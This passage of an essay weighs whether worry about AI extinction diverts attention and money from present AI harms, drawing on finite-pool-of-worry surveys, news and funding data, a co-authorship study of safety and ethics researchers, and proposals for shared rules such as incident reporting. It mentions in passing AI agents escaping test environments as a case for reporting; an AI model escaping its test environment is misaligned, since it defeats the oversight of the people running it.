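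But "incident reporting" can also refer to two different rules. A duty to report break-ins would not have helped Lipps, and nobody would learn about agents escaping from tests through a duty to report arrests after false face matches. Independent audits differ too, since an auditor needs a varied set of photographs to check face-recognition software, but security experts and a record of what the agents did to check whether agents can escape. Both audits require a legal right to inspect a company's systems and a regulator with the staff to use it. A country that creates such a regulator because of wrongful arrests could later give it harder work, if the law doesn't limit it to police software.

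### What "AI safety" means

Attention can also move from one danger to another because a term changes meaning. Fifteen years ago, the few people who talked about "AI safety" mostly meant keeping very advanced systems under human control. The term now also covers offensive answers, fake pictures and chatbots for children. Eliezer Yudkowsky has complained that small modern problems, which obviously wouldn't kill everyone, derailed the original effort, which he began calling "AI notkilleveryoneism". If a minister promises action on AI safety and then introduces age checks, voters who wanted limits on autonomous agents may not notice that she hasn't introduced any, because age checks also count as AI safety.

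News coverage has become vaguer in a similar way. *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI* (2024) compared news coverage of AI before and after ChatGPT's release. Afterwards, warnings made up a much larger share of the coverage, and journalists more often wrote about "AI risks" or "AI dangers" without explaining what the danger was. A reader could think of a lost job, a deepfake or the end of the world. Pollsters who then ask about "the risks of AI" can't tell which of these worries the reader.

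A broad meaning of "safety" can also turn people against a narrower cause. Some people who fear extinction from AI believe that American conservatives came to associate the word with political censorship of chatbots, and also stopped listening to warnings about losing control of AI. Britain's government dealt with the ambiguity in February 2025 by renaming its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and saying that the institute would not focus on bias.

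People can easily avoid this problem by saying "loss of control" or "extinction" when that is what they mean. The confusion also harms both sides. A researcher who studies biased hiring software may find that her work doesn't fit at a conference on "AI safety". But a broad term is also useful because it lets people with different worries support the same regulator.

### Campaigning on jobs while fearing extinction

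That kind of cooperation becomes risky when campaigners hide what they fear most. For example, a group might recruit truck drivers to oppose automation, and leaked emails might later show that its founders consider job losses a minor problem and chose the subject because it polls well. The drivers may reasonably leave. Opponents can then say that every campaign about AI and jobs has a hidden motive, which would hurt honest campaigns too. Nate Soares's advice to speak plainly about extinction is partly a warning about this loss of trust.

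Leaving a reason out of a shared statement is less dangerous than hiding it. Employees of the leading AI companies signed an open letter asking for preparations that would make it possible to slow AI development later. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who worries a great deal about extinction, says he thinks the letter attracted signatures partly because it did not spell out the full threat. People who disagreed about how likely a catastrophe is, or whether it was time to slow down, could sign without pretending to believe something they didn't.

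Trippenbach and colleagues also avoided the worst of the problem, because they published both their strategy and their fear of what advanced AI could do, so anyone they recruit through worries about children can read about both. We don't know whether people would mind. An experiment could test this by giving all participants the same message about jobs, telling half of them that its author mainly fears extinction, and comparing how much the two groups trust the author.

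### Worry and attention have different limits

All of these arguments are stronger if people have a finite pool of worry. This hypothesis was originally meant to explain why concern about the environment rises and falls. Błaszczyk and Dyczek (2025), in *Beyond the finite pool of worry*, review several studies that support it. For example, Argentine farmers who grew more worried about the climate grew less worried about politics, and recessions seemed to reduce concern about the climate in Britain and the United States.

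The COVID-19 pandemic was a much better test, because it gave nearly everyone a large new worry within weeks. In *Effect of “finite pool of worry” and COVID-19*, Evensen, Whitmarsh and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,858 British residents in April 2019 and again in June 2020, when strict restrictions were still in place. If worry were limited, their concern about climate change should have fallen. Their concern did not change on three of the four measures of how serious they thought climate change was. On the fourth, the threat to themselves and their families, it fell by a tenth of a point out of five. When asked which was the bigger threat to the world's future, 55% chose climate change and 33% chose COVID-19.

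The same people had also lived through a year of school strikes and news of Australian bushfires, which might have raised their concern and hidden a fall. About a third of them did not answer the second survey. But Sisco, Constantino and colleagues (2023) found much the same thing in *Examining evidence for the Finite Pool of Worry*, which followed people in the United States, Italy and China during the pandemic. As people worried more about COVID-19, they paid less attention to climate change but did not worry less about it.

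People posted much less about climate change on social media once the pandemic began. Evensen and colleagues found that the share of British tweets containing the word "climate" fell by more than half. The fall was even larger on Facebook, where Spisak, State and colleagues (2022), in *Large-scale decrease in the social salience of climate change*, counted every link that Americans shared. The typical daily share of links that mentioned climate change or global warming was 0.25% before late March 2020 and 0.05% over the following months. The number of such links also fell, so the drop was not only due to people sharing more links about other things. Interest returned briefly during that autumn's wildfires.

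A severe new worry may even increase an old one. Błaszczyk and Dyczek surveyed 2,014 Ukrainians in the autumn of 2023, and more than half said the war had completely changed their lives. Among that group, 56% were highly concerned about extreme weather caused by climate change, compared with 44% of those least affected by the war. Perhaps the war made other disasters easier to imagine. But anxious people may be more likely to report both a large effect from the war and high concern about the weather, and the survey took place only once, so it can't show whether anyone's concern rose. It also asked about extreme weather in the next three years rather than a more distant danger.

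The evidence is mixed. Błaszczyk and Dyczek mention an experiment in which reminding Europeans of COVID-19 or Russian aggression reduced their support for climate policy, and a Norwegian study that found a small fall in climate concern during the pandemic. Overall, though, attention seems much more limited than worry, which fits the results of Hoes and Gilardi's headline experiments. Polls of concern can therefore miss a real distraction. For example, a legislator might worry about both wrongful arrests and runaway agents but have time to hold a hearing on only one of them.

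Attention does not always move away from a neighbouring topic, either. In *Competing for a Finite Pool of Attention in Social Media*, Kalashi, Badie-Modiri and colleagues (2026) studied 645.5 million reposts on Bluesky before and after war broke out between Iran, the United States and Israel on 28 February 2026. They followed the same users over time, so they could see which topics each person turned away from.

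Users who reposted more about the new war also tended to repost more about Israel and the Palestinians. On average, the new war's share of a user's reposts rose by 2.2 percentage points and the share for Israel and the Palestinians rose by 0.3, while the share for other political subjects fell by 3.9. The average share for the war between Russia and Ukraine hardly changed, but nearly half of the users who had focused mainly on that war switched to focusing mainly on the new war.

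If wrongful arrests and runaway agents are related as Israel's two conflicts are, news of one should bring attention to the other and draw it away from topics like taxes or health care. If they are more like two separate wars, people who follow one may drop it for the other. Both stories are about AI, and often about the same companies. But Lipps's case involved police and a face-matching tool, and the July intrusion involved neither, so a reader might well see no connection. Bluesky's users are also unusually interested in politics, and reposting is easier than giving money or holding a hearing.

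### After the warnings of 2023

The warnings of spring 2023 were a natural test of whether attention to future risk reduces attention to present harms, because interest in extinction from AI rose very quickly. If *Nature* was right that it does, attention to present harms should have fallen.

Present harms still seem to be in the news. *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (2025) sorted coverage of AI risks in 27 countries into six groups. Harms to society were the most common subject, followed by threats to people's legal rights. Existential risk came fifth, ahead of only environmental damage. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025) found that journalists gave more weight to tangible social harms than researchers did.

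These rankings can't show whether existential risk displaced other subjects, because a subject's share of the news can fall while the number of articles about it rises. Suppose newspapers published 100 articles about AI risks one year, 60 of them on present harms, and 1,000 the next year, after ChatGPT's release, 400 of them on present harms. The share on present harms would have fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number of articles would have grown more than sixfold.

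Google searches show a similar pattern. People searched for "AI ethics" and "algorithmic bias" more after the warnings of 2023 than in the months between ChatGPT's release and the warnings, but searched less for autonomous weapons. After adjusting for general interest in AI, searches about existential risk were associated with slightly fewer searches about copyright and slightly more about the Algorithmic Justice League, which Joy Buolamwini founded to fight biased software. Most other links were too weak to distinguish from zero. This evidence is weak because many other things affect what people search for, but it shows no sign that one concern takes much attention from the other.

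Funding is harder to dismiss as evidence, because a foundation can't give the same dollar to two groups. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023, three months after the statement on extinction, it gave the League $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Its support for Timnit Gebru's research institute rose from about $333,000 to $550,000 a year. In November 2023, ten American foundations pledged more than $200 million to work that was mostly about AI's present effects.

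Foundations often decide on grants months in advance, so the August grants may reflect plans made before the warnings. Nobody knows what these groups would have received without the warnings, and perhaps it would have been even more. But different donors fund much of the work on extinction, which makes it less likely that more funding for one side meant less for the other.

Some government efforts dealt with both present harms and future risks, while others gave most of their attention to one. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to share the results of their safety tests, and also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and jobs. A meeting has less time to cover both, and at the British government's AI Safety Summit a few days later, three of the four discussions of risk were about extreme dangers and only one was about democracy, rights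 and fairness. The organisers had said that other bodies were better placed to handle present harms.

The emphasis later moved the other way. Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real* says that policymakers turned away from existential risk at the 2025 Paris summit. It supports this shift for now because resources are limited and other risks are more urgent, but says policymakers should understand the longer-term threat. People focused on present harms and people focused on future risks had both lost to those who wanted fewer rules of any kind. A few weeks before Paris, President Trump had revoked Biden's order, ending both its rules on powerful models and its measures on bias.

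Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist and prominent sceptic of AI extinction risk, has said he was wrong about the distraction argument. He pointed out that campaigners on each side had benefited from the other's work since Biden's AI order, though they were generally unwilling to cooperate.

There is less evidence about whether present harms take money and attention from future risk. Answering this would require records showing who funded work on loss of control before and after a scandal, such as the lawsuits over suicides, and whether any of those donors moved their money to children's safety.

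### A divided research field

The unwillingness to work together is easy to see in research. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) measured how often researchers who study the dangers of advanced AI write papers with researchers who study fairness and other present harms. They call the first field safety and the second ethics.

Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They searched these for 114 terms typical of safety research, such as "reward hacking", and 102 typical of ethics research. They then used a language model to remove papers that didn't belong to either field. That left 6,442 papers, of which 2,874 used only safety terms, 2,959 only ethics terms and 609 both. To map who works with whom, they kept the 4,564 authors with at least two papers and linked any two who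 had written a paper together.

They found that 83.1% of collaborations joined two people from the same field. For safety researchers alone the figure was 73.5%, and for ethics researchers 68.2%. It may look odd that the overall figure is higher than both. A collaboration between the fields counts once in the overall figure but appears in each field's own figure. In every 100 collaborations, about 47 joined two safety researchers, 36 joined two ethics researchers and 17 joined one of each:

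- overall: (47 + 36) / 100 = 83%
- safety: 47 / (47 + 17) = 73%
- ethics: 36 / (36 + 17) = 68%

If these people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, only about half of the collaborations would have stayed within a single field, so the division is real and large. But the figures match this closely only if every author counted belongs to one of two fields, and 51% of the 4,564 authors had used the terms of both. Roytburg and Miller must have either excluded these people from the calculation or assigned each of them to one field. Either way, the headline figure is little evidence about the half of the researchers who are most likely to connect the fields.

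Roytburg and Miller also argue that the connection between the fields is fragile because it depends on very few people. Most of this dependence, however, arises because a few people write a great many papers, which is true of almost any field. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest co-author chains linking a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, but the figure was still 52.9% when Roytburg and Miller randomly shuffled the "safety" and "ethics" labels. A better sign of separation is that only 16.9% of pairs from different fields are within five steps of each other, compared with 21.5% after shuffling.

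None of this shows that one field takes people or money from the other. Dentists and heart surgeons also mostly write papers within their own fields, yet nobody thinks that dentistry is taking surgeons away from hospitals. To find out whether one field is losing out to the other, researchers would have to follow people and money over time, looking for signs such as many new safety researchers having previously worked on fairness, or universities closing posts in one field to open them in the other. Co-authorship data can't be used to detect such shifts, and the study also leaves out work that appears only in journals, company reports or preprints.

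A deep division between the two fields may even make it less likely that research on present harms takes people or funding from research on future risks. A fairness researcher with legal training and a Ford Foundation grant would not otherwise have been hired by a laboratory to study reward hacking. Competition is more likely over people who could do either job, which presumably includes many of the authors who use both sets of terms.

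Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, warn that division can still do damage, because policymakers who see experts quarrelling may treat them as rival interest groups and ignore both. They give the example of nanotechnology, where a public dispute between two prominent scientists in 2003 turned a complicated subject into a fight between two camps. By contrast, scientists who opposed anti-missile defences in the 1950s and 1960s kept to agreed policy goals and helped prepare the way for the 1972 treaty limiting those defences. Both outcomes had many other causes, but the second shows that experts can influence policy by agreeing on a specific aim.

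### Agreeing on a rule for different reasons

Stix and Maas propose that the two sides use what constitutional lawyers call an *incompletely theorised agreement*, in which people support the same rule without settling why it is right. For example, the countries that adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948 agreed on a list of rights, though they disagreed about where rights come from. Such an agreement makes sense when a practical problem is urgent and the underlying dispute won't end soon, conditions that fit the dispute about extinction through AI fairly well.

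They suggest several areas where this could work. One is military AI, where campaigners with near-term and long-term worries had already cooperated. Another is disinformation, which harms elections now and could leave a society unable to agree on how to respond to a later catastrophe. A third is rules for publishing research that others could misuse. The open letter from the AI companies' employees is a more recent example of the same approach.

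With this approach, a civil rights lawyer and a researcher who fears an AI takeover could support the same incident-reporting bill. The lawyer wants to know when a police force relies on a false match, and the researcher wants to know when an AI agent leaves its test environment. They need to agree on who must report what, to whom and how quickly, but not on the probability of extinction.

Stix and Maas acknowledge several weaknesses. If the agreement is only that companies should act "responsibly", it achieves nothing and may stop people from noticing how much they disagree. An early compromise can also end a discussion that would have led to a better policy. And the agreement may break down when circumstances change, because the parties never said what would satisfy them. For example, a resident who opposes a data centre because of her power bill may drop her objection when the company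 offers to pay it. Her ally who fears losing control of AI will still object, and will need new allies.
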